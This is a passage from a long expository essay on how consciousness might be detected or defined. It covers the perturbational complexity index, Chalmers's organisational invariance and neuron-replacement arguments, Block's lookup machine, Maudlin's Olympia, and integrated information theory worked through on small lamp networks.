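Despite these problems, people without a cerebellum are still conscious. They wake up, see, feel pain and describe what they feel, whereas extensive damage to the cortex and the structures connected with it can leave a person permanently unresponsive. The obvious explanation is that the arrangement of the neurons matters more than their number. The cerebellum consists largely of small, repeated circuits that work in parallel, while regions of the cortex send signals back and forth.

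The cases show that a person can be conscious without most of the neurons people usually have. They don't rule out that the cerebellum might have experiences of its own that it can't report, since speech depends on other parts of the brain.

The African elephant also has about three times as many neurons as a human being. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion, of which 251 billion are in the cerebellum. That leaves only about 6 billion elsewhere, compared with about 17 billion in a person. These counts don't show that elephants are less conscious than people, but having more neurons in total isn't enough to rank them as more conscious.

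### Sending a pulse into the brain

If the arrangement matters, a way to measure it in a living brain would help. Doctors could use one too, because they usually judge whether patients are conscious by how they respond, and some patients with brain injuries are conscious but can't move or speak. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) introduced the *perturbational complexity index* for this purpose.

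The method starts with a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head. The coil carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*). The changing magnetic field makes neurons in a small area of cortex fire, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity for the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers repeat the pulse a couple of hundred times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse tends to cancel out.

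They use the average to estimate which places in the cortex responded, and when. They record this in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused significant activity at that place and moment, and 0 if it didn't.

They then measure how well the table compresses. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string with a complexity of more than a million bits and print the first one it found, and that string would then have a short program after all. Casali's team used a practical substitute that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv devised. It reads the digits from left to right and starts a new piece each time it has read a run that did not occur earlier. The last piece simply ends where the string does:

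```
0101010101010101   ───▶   0 | 1 | 01010101010101               3 pieces
0001101001000101   ───▶   0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101      6 pieces
```

The strings are equally long, but the more regular one has fewer pieces. If the table has L entries and yields c pieces, the index is

c × log₂L / (L × H).

H equals −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of 1s in the table. Dividing by H keeps a table from scoring low merely because it contains few 1s or few 0s. The index is close to 0 for a very regular table and close to 1 for a random one.

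A response can compress well for different reasons. While one volunteer was awake, a pulse produced a varied pattern across much of the cortex, and the index was 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response, and the index fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep activated a large part of the cortex, but many regions responded in much the same way at the same time, so the index rose only to 0.23. A high index requires activity that spreads widely and differs between regions.

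### How well the index works

Casali tested 32 healthy people. When they were awake, the index was always between 0.44 and 0.67, regardless of where on the cortex the pulse went or how strong it was, as long as it exceeded a minimum strength. In deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics, the index was between 0.12 and 0.31. People under light sedation had values in between. One volunteer had a value of 0.46 during a phase of sleep in which dreams are common, and reported a dream on waking.

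The team also tested 20 patients with brain injuries. Six were in a vegetative state, meaning they were awake at times but showed no signs of awareness, and their values were between 0.19 and 0.31. Two others, who were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes, had values between 0.51 and 0.62.

A later, larger study by Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, began with 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* gives the cut-off as 0.31. The researchers chose the cut-off to fit these same people, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. In a better test, they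 applied the cut-off to 38 patients who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, and it classed 36 of them (94.7 per cent) as conscious.

Casarotto and colleagues also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, and nine had values as high as those of conscious people. They suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that doesn't show in their behaviour. That may be right, but high values in unconscious patients would look the same, and the patients couldn't report whether they were conscious.

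A large dose of ketamine makes people unresponsive but often gives them vivid dreams. In an experiment published in 2015, people under ketamine had high values on the index and reported such dreams afterwards, while people under xenon or propofol had low values and reported none. So the index doesn't merely measure whether someone responds.

The measure can still misclassify people. *Assessing awareness in severe Alzheimer's disease* used a variant with a different scale, on which the threshold is about 21. One of six healthy older adults scored 13, and three patients with severe Alzheimer's disease scored between 16.5 and 22.7. The sample is too small to show how often such errors happen, but a low score does not prove that a person is unconscious.

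### A response is not a description

The index uses a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity, but applies it only to the pattern that a pulse causes in the brain, after averaging has removed most of the noise. The result therefore depends on how different parts of the cortex affect one another. A recording of television static would be almost impossible to compress, and so would a complete list of a sleeping brain's molecules, but neither fact would raise the index. Its success therefore does not show that complexity by itself is the mark of consciousness.

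The index is therefore experimentally related to the counterfactual condition, because the pulse shows what the brain would do if disturbed, which a recording of undisturbed activity may not show. But the index doesn't establish that experience depends on what would have happened. The connections that shape the brain's response to a pulse also shape its activity without one, so experience could depend on either the brain's possible responses or its actual activity.

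A high value on the index does not mean the same thing in other systems. A small disturbance in a storm can spread in a complicated way, and changing one cell in a Rule 110 row can alter later cells in an irregular pattern. A table recording those effects as 0s and 1s might well be hard to compress. Researchers have also used a version of the index on computer models of people's brains. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* reports that simulated pulses gave average values of 130 for models of healthy people, 122 for models of minimally conscious patients and 116 for models of unresponsive patients. The models reproduce the order found in patients, but this is hardly evidence that the models of healthy people were more conscious than the models of unresponsive patients.

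The cut-off of 0.31 is meaningful because researchers compared it with people's reports of their own experiences, and those people had similar brains. Similarly, a temperature of 39°C is a sign of illness in a person but not in bathwater. To find a cut-off for storms or computers, researchers would first need another way to tell which of them are conscious.

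## Functional organisation as the criterion

Functionalists think that a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, so they look for a criterion of consciousness in those interactions. They then have to say which kind of interaction is needed, and why it matters and the material doesn't.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's *functional organisation* by its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on any inputs. A combinatorial-state automaton contains the same information. His *principle of organisational invariance* is that if one system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, will have the same kind of experiences when it is in the corresponding state. The states must correspond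 because a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of one who is awake. A grain is fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a human brain.

Many people find the principle hard to believe. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could, in theory, organise itself like the neurons of a brain, and it seems bizarre that this would create a new mind. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do create a mind, and that this is equally bizarre.

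He proposes the principle as a law of nature, so he can admit that an unconscious copy of a person is conceivable. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle doesn't imply that anything without neurons could be conscious. Nobody can make a working bicycle chain out of cheese, and perhaps no material other than neurons can support the required organisation.

### What a simulation reproduces

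Chalmers calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, or replacing a part with another that does the same job. Most properties, including flying and digestion, are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane can keep its causal organisation while it sits on the ground, and metal parts that affected one another as a stomach's parts do would not break down food.

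Organisational invariants are properties that depend only on a system's causal organisation. A simulation with the same causal organisation as its original reproduces these properties and only represents the rest, so a simulated adding machine really adds, but a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything. Whether a simulated brain with the same causal organisation as the original would be conscious therefore depends on whether experience is an organisational invariant.

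Critics complain that functionalists simply assume consciousness is like adding, which any system with the right organisation can do. Chalmers does define some mental properties by their causal role. Learning, for instance, is whatever plays a certain role, so anything with the same organisation as a learner, in suitable surroundings, also learns. But he doesn't think feelings can be defined this way, so he argues separately that experience depends on organisation.

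### Replacing neurons one at a time

The argument begins by supposing that the principle is false. A silicon copy of a conscious person could then have the same functional organisation but no experiences. Surgeons could in theory turn the person into the copy by small steps. They would first replace one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals and produces the same outputs. They would then replace a neighbouring neuron, let the two chips exchange digital signals directly, and continue until no neurons were left. The organisation would stay the same throughout, so the person's behaviour would too.

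The experiences must disappear at some point during the replacement. If they vanish all at once, replacing a single neuron with its chip removes a full field of experience, and surgeons could switch the experience on and off by swapping the two. Chalmers says the fundamental laws of nature contain no other break like this. Surgeons could also replace the neuron's parts in steps, and changing a few molecules would then remove the whole field of experience.

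If the experiences fade gradually, there must be someone halfway between the human and the silicon copy, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He is rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Rational, attentive, conscious people can usually judge their own experiences fairly well, so Chalmers thinks Joe is very unlikely to be possible and concludes that the silicon copy would be conscious.

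This argument is about whether the copy has experiences at all. A second one, which he calls "dancing qualia", also covers the possibility that the copy has different ones, such as blue where the person sees red:

1. Divide the replacements into a dozen equal stages. Since the first and last systems have different experiences, two neighbouring stages must differ somewhere, although less than a tenth of the brain has changed between them.
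2. Take the earlier of these two systems and build the later one's silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them.
3. Flipping the switch turns one system into the other, so the experience changes, perhaps from red to blue.
4. The rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit, so the person can't report the change, remember it or act on it.
5. Someone could flip the switch back and forth while red and blue alternated before an attentive person who never noticed.

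Chalmers finds the last step absurd and so rejects the supposition that led to it. He also extends the argument from chips to simulations. In this version, little demons replace the neurons and pass on the same signals. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbours, and the merging continues until a single demon keeps track of the whole brain with marks on slips of paper. He thinks the original experiences would remain, though they would belong to the whole system and not to the demon.

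### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The switch argument depends on what counts as noticing. Chalmers thinks that to notice something is to enter a state with certain effects, so a person whose brain goes on working as before can't have noticed anything. But John Searle imagined a patient who is going blind as the chips go in and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could be this desire, because all the brain's causal processes are the same as before. Someone who thinks felt desires depend on neurons won't accept this, since they already believe that two people's brains can have the same causal organisation while the people feel different things.

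The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* cites a related objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says the argument has an "audience problem". The argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that a silicon person would be conscious. These people don't trust the silicon person's reports of experience, so they have no reason to trust those of someone who is half silicon.

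Schwitzgebel's objection is strong against anyone who treats the patient's reports as proof. Chalmers relies more on how odd it would be for a rational person to be so badly mistaken, but everything we know about rational people comes from people with neurons. He seems right to say that his argument isn't a proof and shows only that denying the principle is harder to defend than its opponents expected.

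The same forum post gives reasons to doubt that the chips are possible. A neuron responds to chemicals that arrive at particular places on its surface, and it makes and releases chemicals of its own. A chip that did all this, as quickly and in the same space, might turn out to be another neuron. As Mogensen's point implies, the principle would then still be true, but much less useful to anyone hoping to build a conscious computer.

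Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to systems organised like something already known to be conscious. Storms and planets aren't organised like brains, so the principle leaves open whether they have experiences of some other kind.

### Block's conversation machine

We could fill the gap by looking at what a system can do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* distinguishes two views called computational functionalism. The first, associated with Turing, is that a mind is anything that produces the right outputs from its inputs. The second, held by Chalmers and most recent philosophers, is that how it does so also matters. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by sorting short pieces and merging them.

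In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that makes the first view hard to accept. Its builders list every series of messages that a person could type in an hour and choose a sensible reply to each. The machine finds the conversation so far in this list and prints the matching reply. It can print remarks about poetry, complaints about the weather and claims that it has feelings, but Block thought it had no intelligence because it only looks up replies.

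Nobody could build this machine, because if a person sent just ten messages, choosing each from a billion possibilities, the list would need 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good conversation may therefore be decent evidence that a real machine does something more interesting than searching a list. But the example still shows that having a mind doesn't consist in conversing well. It also shows how little the counterfactual condition requires, since the machine would have replied sensibly to all the messages it never received.

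### Three proposals about the right method

Researchers studying human consciousness have proposed several kinds of organisation that might matter for it. The psychologist Bernard Baars suggested *global availability*. A brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and on his theory people are conscious of the information that wins a competition to become available to all of them. For example, a driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, say "red", remember the light later and worry about being late.

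The neuroscientist Victor Lamme emphasised *recurrent processing*, in which signals return to the areas they came from. When someone looks at a picture, activity first sweeps forward through the brain's visual areas, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. A picture shown very briefly and followed immediately by a pattern often goes unseen. According to Lamme, the forward sweep still happens, but the pattern disrupts the feedback.

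A third proposal is *self-modelling*, in which a system represents its own condition and uses that representation to control itself. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) describes the human self as such a model, one that represents billions of cooperating cells as a single agent.

The proposals give different results for the same systems:

| | Global availability | Recurrent processing | Self-modelling |
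|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Only in the sense that every body pulls on every other | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | Only through the room | No |
| Block's machine | No | Only through the record of the conversation | No |
| Simulated brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The planets satisfy the recurrence condition, because Jupiter's pull on Saturn changes Saturn's pull on Jupiter. They don't satisfy Baars's condition, because no information competes to be broadcast to the rest of the system. A thermostat doesn't satisfy Baars's condition either, because it sends one reading to one heater. It satisfies the recurrence condition only if the room is part of the system, because the heater affects the next reading only by warming the room. Fitz cites a theorem that every good regulator contains a model of what it regulates, which for a thermostat would be the room and not the thermostat itself.

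Block's machine can print that it is tired, but its condition doesn't affect the answer. If half its parts were about to fail, it would still print the answer its builders wrote. The simulated brain gets three yeses on the assumption that it reproduces the interactions of a real brain, but critics of simulation dispute that assumption.

None of the three conditions is very demanding as it stands. On an ordinary laptop, many programs can use the information that the battery is low, and one may dim the screen while another saves a file. Programs on the laptop run in loops, and the laptop measures its own temperature and slows down when it gets too hot. *Computational Modeling and Consciousness* (2023), a commentary on work by Bridewell and Isaac, endorses their view that consciousness can't be so easy to produce that one person could write a conscious program alone in an afternoon. Defenders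 can demand richer versions of each condition, but then they have to say how rich. The evidence for the conditions comes from comparing conscious and unconscious processes in human brains, which differ from laptops in many other ways.

### The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis

Fitz states a recent version of the functionalist answer, called the *Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*. In this version, consciousness is a functional property of computational systems capable of second-order perception, and it does not depend on any particular material. Second-order perception is, roughly, perceiving that one is perceiving. Fitz illustrates self-awareness with a meditator who intends to attend to the breath, drifts off, and then suddenly notices having drifted off.

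Fitz proposes to study the hypothesis with a two-layer simulation. The lower layer is a cellular automaton, which serves as the physical world. The upper layer is a network of small neural models, each of which observes part of that world, predicts what will happen there and sends its predictions to other models. Fitz expects the models to develop a shared language as they bring their predictions into agreement, and eventually to describe themselves in it. On this theory, consciousness comes from the communication between models, not from any one of them.

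Every cell in the lower layer follows the automaton's rule, but only certain patterns built on it would model themselves. However, the experiment could only show that self-models appear. The hypothesis asserts that a network with a shared self-model feels something, which a sceptic could deny while accepting every experimental result. Fitz also describes human society as a system of communicating minds and places it in a series of levels of awareness, so the hypothesis may apply to much more than brains and computers.

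### Maudlin's machine

Baars, Lamme and Fitz all describe how a system's parts affect one another. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues that a machine can run a program while its parts do almost nothing, and that this rules out a computational theory of consciousness.

Maudlin supposes that running a certain program on certain data produces a toothache, and that a clockwork machine called Klara can run it. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The machine reads a trough by lowering a float into it and changes it by filling or draining it.

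Maudlin then rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. If she returns to a trough, he puts a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level. Klara now moves steadily along the row, and a much simpler device can take her place. It is an arm that passes over the troughs once and does to each whatever Klara did. The start of a run might look like this:

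```
trough              1st      2nd      3rd      4th
water level         full     empty    empty    full
what the arm does   drains   nothing  fills    nothing
```

The arm makes all of Klara's changes in the right order, but it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs. Functionalists can therefore say that the arm isn't running the program and has no toothache.

Maudlin then adds the missing alternatives by placing a complete copy of Klara beside each trough. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached by the time the arm got to that trough. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the third trough were full when the arm arrived, its float would rise and pull out the block. The third copy would then continue the program correctly, and another chain would stop the arm. The arm and the copies together make up a machine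 called Olympia. Olympia does what the program requires whatever data it starts with, so it meets the counterfactual condition.

During the toothache, however, every trough has the expected water level. The floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack and no gear turns in any of the copies. All the activity is in the arm and the water, exactly as it was before the copies arrived. This brings three claims into conflict:

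- Any system that runs the program on those data has a toothache.
- No system has a toothache unless it performs some nontrivial computation.
- Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity have the same experiences while they do so.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, the second implies that the arm alone doesn't, and the third implies that the two can't differ in this respect. Maudlin keeps the third claim and gives up the first.

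He sharpens the conflict with two smaller changes. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy without touching them. The metal would jam the copy if its wooden block ever came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and her toothache should stop. In the other, the chains slowly rust, and the toothache should stop once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing about the run has changed. Bishop's argument instead deletes the branches that a run doesn't use, and reaches a similar conclusion.

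### Replies to Maudlin

A functionalist could say that the activity does differ, because different things would have happened if the troughs had been different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near changes where other shots would go, but the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons.

A part might also contribute by staying still. People can infer from a smoke alarm's silence that there is no fire, but only if its battery works. Maudlin agrees that a chain carries information in this way when it works but not when it is rusty. He thinks information is therefore too abstract to explain a toothache, because information can come and go without any physical process along the chain.

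Functionalists can also reject the third claim, as defenders of integrated information theory do because they think inactive parts count. But then, as Maudlin points out, cutting a connection that plays no part in a person's brain activity could end their consciousness without changing which neurons fire. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* adds Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting ones that would have stayed silent anyway.

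Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep both computation and the third claim. He thinks computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave a certain way in given conditions, such as a glass's tendency to break when it falls. The glass is still fragile when someone stands ready to catch it, because its fragility depends on the glass. Similarly, whether the arm is computing would depend on the arm and the troughs, not on idle machinery nearby. Since the water level doesn't affect the arm, the natural conclusion is that the arm isn't running the program, with or without the copies.

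Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's rescue fails. The counterfactual condition was supposed to rule out conscious rocks, so anyone who weakens it to meet Maudlin's objection needs another way to rule them out. Klein also has to explain why the rusting chain isn't part of the material that computes, since rust changes the chain's own properties. If his only reason is that the chain didn't move, the same reasoning would exclude every neuron that stays silent while someone sees red.

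A functionalist may do better to require that the parts actually cause one another's changes. Maudlin leaves room for this, saying that his argument doesn't count against a brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes, if each part acts on the next as neurons do. In Olympia, the position of one arm stands in for everything that went on inside Klara. Under this requirement, meeting the counterfactual condition could still be necessary for consciousness but wouldn't be sufficient.

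### How finely the organisation must match

Requiring real interaction doesn't settle which parts have to interact. We can describe the same brain as two connected hemispheres, a few hundred regions, billions of neurons or a far larger number of molecules. A fairly simple program might have the same experiences as a brain if it only had to match it region by region, but if every molecule had to match, perhaps only a brain could have them.

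Requiring a grain fine enough to determine behaviour doesn't exclude Block's machine. Someone could describe a person as a single component with a different state for every possible history of inputs. That description would determine everything the person might do, and a large enough lookup table would match it. Elsewhere Chalmers asks for a level that determines how behaviour is *caused*, which does exclude the table, but behaviour has causes at every level from hemispheres to molecules.

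Hilary Putnam's original case for functionalism has a similar weakness. He argued that pain can't depend on the details of the nervous system, because octopuses and humans have very different nervous systems yet both seem to feel pain. According to the forum post on computational functionalism, this works only for pain in a broad sense, as something that makes animals avoid injury. Whether pain *feels* the same to an octopus is a separate question, and anyone who answers yes because pain plays the same role in both species has already assumed functionalism.

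Physical facts set some limits. Chalmers points out that brains are noisy, so a mental process that depended on the tenth decimal place of some voltage would hardly ever work, and a description can leave out details that small. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the exact timing of nerve impulses seems to matter in some cases, such as smell, so a description that gives only average firing rates may be too coarse. The forum post suggests that brains probably have no separate level of software. Computers have one because people need to load new programs, but brains evolved without that need.

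Timing is also a problem, because standard definitions of computation count steps and ignore how long they take. Maudlin describes a machine that performs one step every thousand years and lies in pieces for the other 999. It would still be running its program, so if that program produces a toothache, the computational theory implies that the machine has one toothache lasting the whole run. A functionalist can include the speed of each step in the organisation that has to match. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* treats this as a refinement of functionalism, but it is another choice that the definition of computation leaves open.

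Within these limits, several descriptions of the same brain are true. A functionalist can use a measure such as effective information to select one, but still needs a reason to think that its level of description is the one that matters to experience.

The replacement arguments can't supply that reason. Replacing each neuron with an equivalent chip keeps the organisation the same at the level of neurons and at every coarser level, so it can't show which level matters. The reasoning also seems to work for much larger parts. Suppose surgeons replaced a tenth of the brain with a lookup table that sent the same signals to the rest. The person would still report, remember and do the same things, so they would have just as little chance to notice a change when someone flipped the switch. If that shows that the experience stays the same, surgeons could then replace the other nine-tenths and combine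 the ten tables into one, which would be very like Block's machine. To avoid this, a functionalist has to explain why an unnoticed change of experience is absurd when a chip replaces a neuron but acceptable when a table replaces a larger part of the brain.

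## Physical causal structure and living organisation as criteria

Functionalists struggle to say which level of a brain's organisation matters to experience. Some of their critics think no level of computational organisation is enough, because computation doesn't produce experience at all. They think two systems can perform the same computation while only one is conscious, because the systems differ physically. Defenders of integrated information theory look for the difference in how a system's parts affect one another, while others look for it in what living things do to stay alive.

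### From experience to a table of probabilities

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created *integrated information theory*, or IIT. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). This version starts from experience rather than the brain. They list five properties they think every experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. For example, someone who wakes up facing a white wall doesn't see the left half of the room separately from the right half, or see the wall behind their head.

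They then look for a physical counterpart to each property. In their terms, a thing exists physically if it has *cause-effect power*, meaning it can both affect something and be affected. A conscious system must have this power over itself, as a single whole with definite limits. They regard the full list of physical properties as necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

Albantakis and colleagues call this step an "inference to a good explanation", so they don't claim to have proved it. The claim of sufficiency is especially open to doubt. Even if everything conscious has the physical properties on the list, something without experience might have them too. The theory therefore needs support from its explanations of facts about brains. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of epileptic seizures,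 in which a person may lose consciousness even though large regions of the brain are very active and closely connected. IIT explains this by the neurons all firing together, which leaves the brain with few different states to be in. The same reasoning led to the perturbational complexity index.

The calculation begins with a table that gives the probability of each possible next state from each present state. As with the lamps on the timer, watching isn't enough, so an experimenter has to intervene by setting the system to each state in turn and recording what follows. The units must also be separate parts that someone could change one at a time, as in Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton. For the two wired lamps, where A takes B's last value and B takes the opposite of A's, the table is:

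| State now (A, B) | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 11 | Next 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Two lamps with and without feedback

If both lamps are off, the next state will certainly be 01, whereas from a random starting state the chance of 01 would be one in four. The present state therefore makes 01 four times as likely, which counts as log₂4, or 2, units of information.

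IIT then tests whether the lamps have this effect as one system. A *partition* divides a system into parts and replaces the signals between them with random ones, in one direction or in both. The resulting loss is

φ = p × log₂(p / q),

where p is the probability that the present state leads to the next one in the intact system, and q is that probability after the cut.

| What the partition cuts | Probability that 00 leads to 01 | φ | φ divided by connections cut |
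|---|---|---|---|
| The wire from B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| The wire from A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both wires | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

The calculation uses the partition with the lowest figure in the last column, where the system is easiest to divide. Here all three tie, so Albantakis and colleagues' rule for ties selects the one with the largest φ. They also require the calculation to run backwards, from the present state to the state that probably caused it, and they use the smaller of the two results. Each state of the lamps has exactly one predecessor, so the backward result is the same. The *system integrated information*, written φs, is therefore 2.

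The wired lamps reverse both digits in two ticks, but three pairs of lamps in a row can do the same without feedback. The second pair applies the same rule as before to the first pair's values, and the third pair applies it to the second pair's values. The first pair goes dark after one tick unless the user sets it again. If the user sets the first pair to 01, the second pair shows 11 at the next tick, and the third pair shows 10 at the tick after that. The wired lamps also go from 01 to 11 to 10, and the two devices agree for the other three settings.

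In the row, signals travel only from left to right. A partition that blocks signals from right to left therefore changes nothing, so q equals p and φs is 0, because log₂1 is 0. The same is true of any smaller group of lamps in the row. If IIT is correct, the wired pair has a tiny amount of experience and the row has none, although the two produce identical outputs from identical inputs.

In later work on IIT, Marshall and colleagues say that a system needs some indeterminism to define a range of alternative states for itself, and so to have cause-effect power of its own. The lamps in this example would then seem not to qualify if they were perfectly reliable, and would need to misfire occasionally. On this version of IIT, a fully deterministic system would apparently not be conscious, even though determinism was the reason given for thinking that every system computes.

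### Only the maximum counts

Many overlapping groups of units can have a φs above zero. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of three units in which one pair has a φs of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and one member of the pair alone has 0.06. Only the pair, which has the highest value, counts as a *complex*, and only a complex has an experience. The units outside it are part of its surroundings. The same rule selects the grain, so the units might be neurons, groups of neurons or molecules, and a step might last a millisecond or a second.

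Once the complex is identified, a second calculation determines how every subset of its units affects every other subset and how these effects overlap. The resulting structure is supposed to be the experience itself. Its total, written Φ, measures how much consciousness there is.

This gives IIT an answer to where a conscious system ends, which functionalists find hard to settle. But it also implies, oddly, that if a conscious group of units became part of a larger group with a higher φs, the smaller group's experience would cease, even if every unit in it kept working much as before.

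The maximum is also very hard to find. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains that the number of states, groups and partitions grows exponentially with the number of units, so researchers can do the full calculation only for very small networks. Marshall and colleagues add that no one has systematically checked the existing shortcuts against the exact value. A storm is harder still, because the theory's mathematics requires finitely many states and discrete steps, and someone would first have to divide the air into units.

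### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply IIT to a simple computer that simulates a target system of four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is on or off. The computer has 117 units. Four registers hold the simulated values of P, Q, R and S, and other units store, as a program, the table that determines the target's next state. A multiplexer, a selecting circuit, uses the present values and the program to find the next values, and a clock controls when the registers update. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but otherwise the simulated values go through the same series of states as the target indefinitely.

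A network of 117 units has more than 10³⁵ possible groups. The analysis was feasible because so much of the computer's activity passes through a few central components, which allows shortcuts. The results were very different for the two systems:

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |
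| φs of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |

Findlay and colleagues also tried coarser descriptions, which group several units into one and several updates into a single step. None of these descriptions reproduced the target's causal structure. The researchers then reprogrammed the computer to simulate a different target, four cells that follow Rule 110. The new target's causal structure was unlike the first one's, but the computer's causal structure hardly changed. They conclude that two systems can perform the same function without having the same experiences, and that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without having that person's experiences.

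This conclusion is about how the computer works, not what it's made of. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expected this of *neuromorphic* hardware, whose circuits connect much as neurons do. Cerullo himself thinks IIT fails as a measure of consciousness.

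Findlay and colleagues' result is a calculation within IIT and gives no independent reason to believe the theory, since nobody can check whether the target feels anything. It also doesn't show that the computer lacks the target's *computational* structure. The four registers are separate parts, and changing one would later change the others as the target's table requires. The computer therefore seems to implement the target's combinatorial-state automaton, which is all Chalmers requires. The answer differs under IIT because it also depends on the machinery between the registers. P acts on Q directly in the target, while every influence in the computer passes through the same multiplexer.

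A functionalist will ask why physical causal structure should matter to experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) raises this objection using versions of the neuron-replacement thought experiment. If a conventional computer gradually took over the work of someone's neurons, the person would go on describing vivid experiences, but IIT implies that the descriptions would at some point become false. Defenders of IIT accept that this would happen, as does Searle.

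### Grids of simple gates

IIT also seems to attribute consciousness to systems that hardly anyone expects to have it. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson looked for systems that do something trivial but are very hard to divide into separate parts. One of his examples was a circuit for decoding a Reed-Solomon code, a standard method of correcting errors in stored data. He writes in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, under IIT, a large enough circuit of this kind would apparently be vastly more conscious than a person.

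Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 2014 reply and added that Aaronson's cleverly connected circuits weren't necessary, because a flat grid of exclusive-OR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Each gate affects only its neighbours. A cut across a square grid of a million gates has to separate about a thousand neighbouring pairs, whereas a cut across a line of the same number separates only one. Aaronson pointed out that, by IIT's standards, rearranging the gates from a line into a square could therefore be enough to produce a mind.

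Tononi's defence was that people underestimate simple experiences. Someone staring at a blank wall may be thinking about nothing, but they still see the wall as spread out, with countless places that lie next to one another, overlap or contain others. Parts of the visual cortex are arranged like grids, and Albantakis describes later work that derives the extended feel of space from the causal structure of grids. If this account of space is right, we should expect a grid to be conscious.

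The defence explains why a grid in a brain might contribute to an experience of space, but it gives no evidence that a grid on its own has that experience. Aaronson's objection doesn't refute IIT either, because it relies on a strong intuition about an unfamiliar object, and people's intuitions about strange minds may be poor. But IIT's defenders need some ordinary judgments about what is unconscious to test their theory. They count it as a success that IIT explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness, although the cerebellum couldn't report an experience if it had one.

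The grids also make it harder to predict what IIT implies about storms. Neighbouring small regions of air in a storm push on each other, so the air is connected much like a three-dimensional grid. The whole storm would still not be a complex if some much smaller group of molecules had a higher φs. Nobody knows whether such a group exists, and IIT's defenders can't assume that one does.

### The unfolding argument

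The row of lamps that copied the wired pair is a small example of a general result. Engineers can *unfold* any network with feedback into one without it by using a new copy of the units for each step of a run, so longer runs need more copies. If a brain's neurons updated every millisecond, one second of activity would need a thousand copies of all 86 billion neurons.

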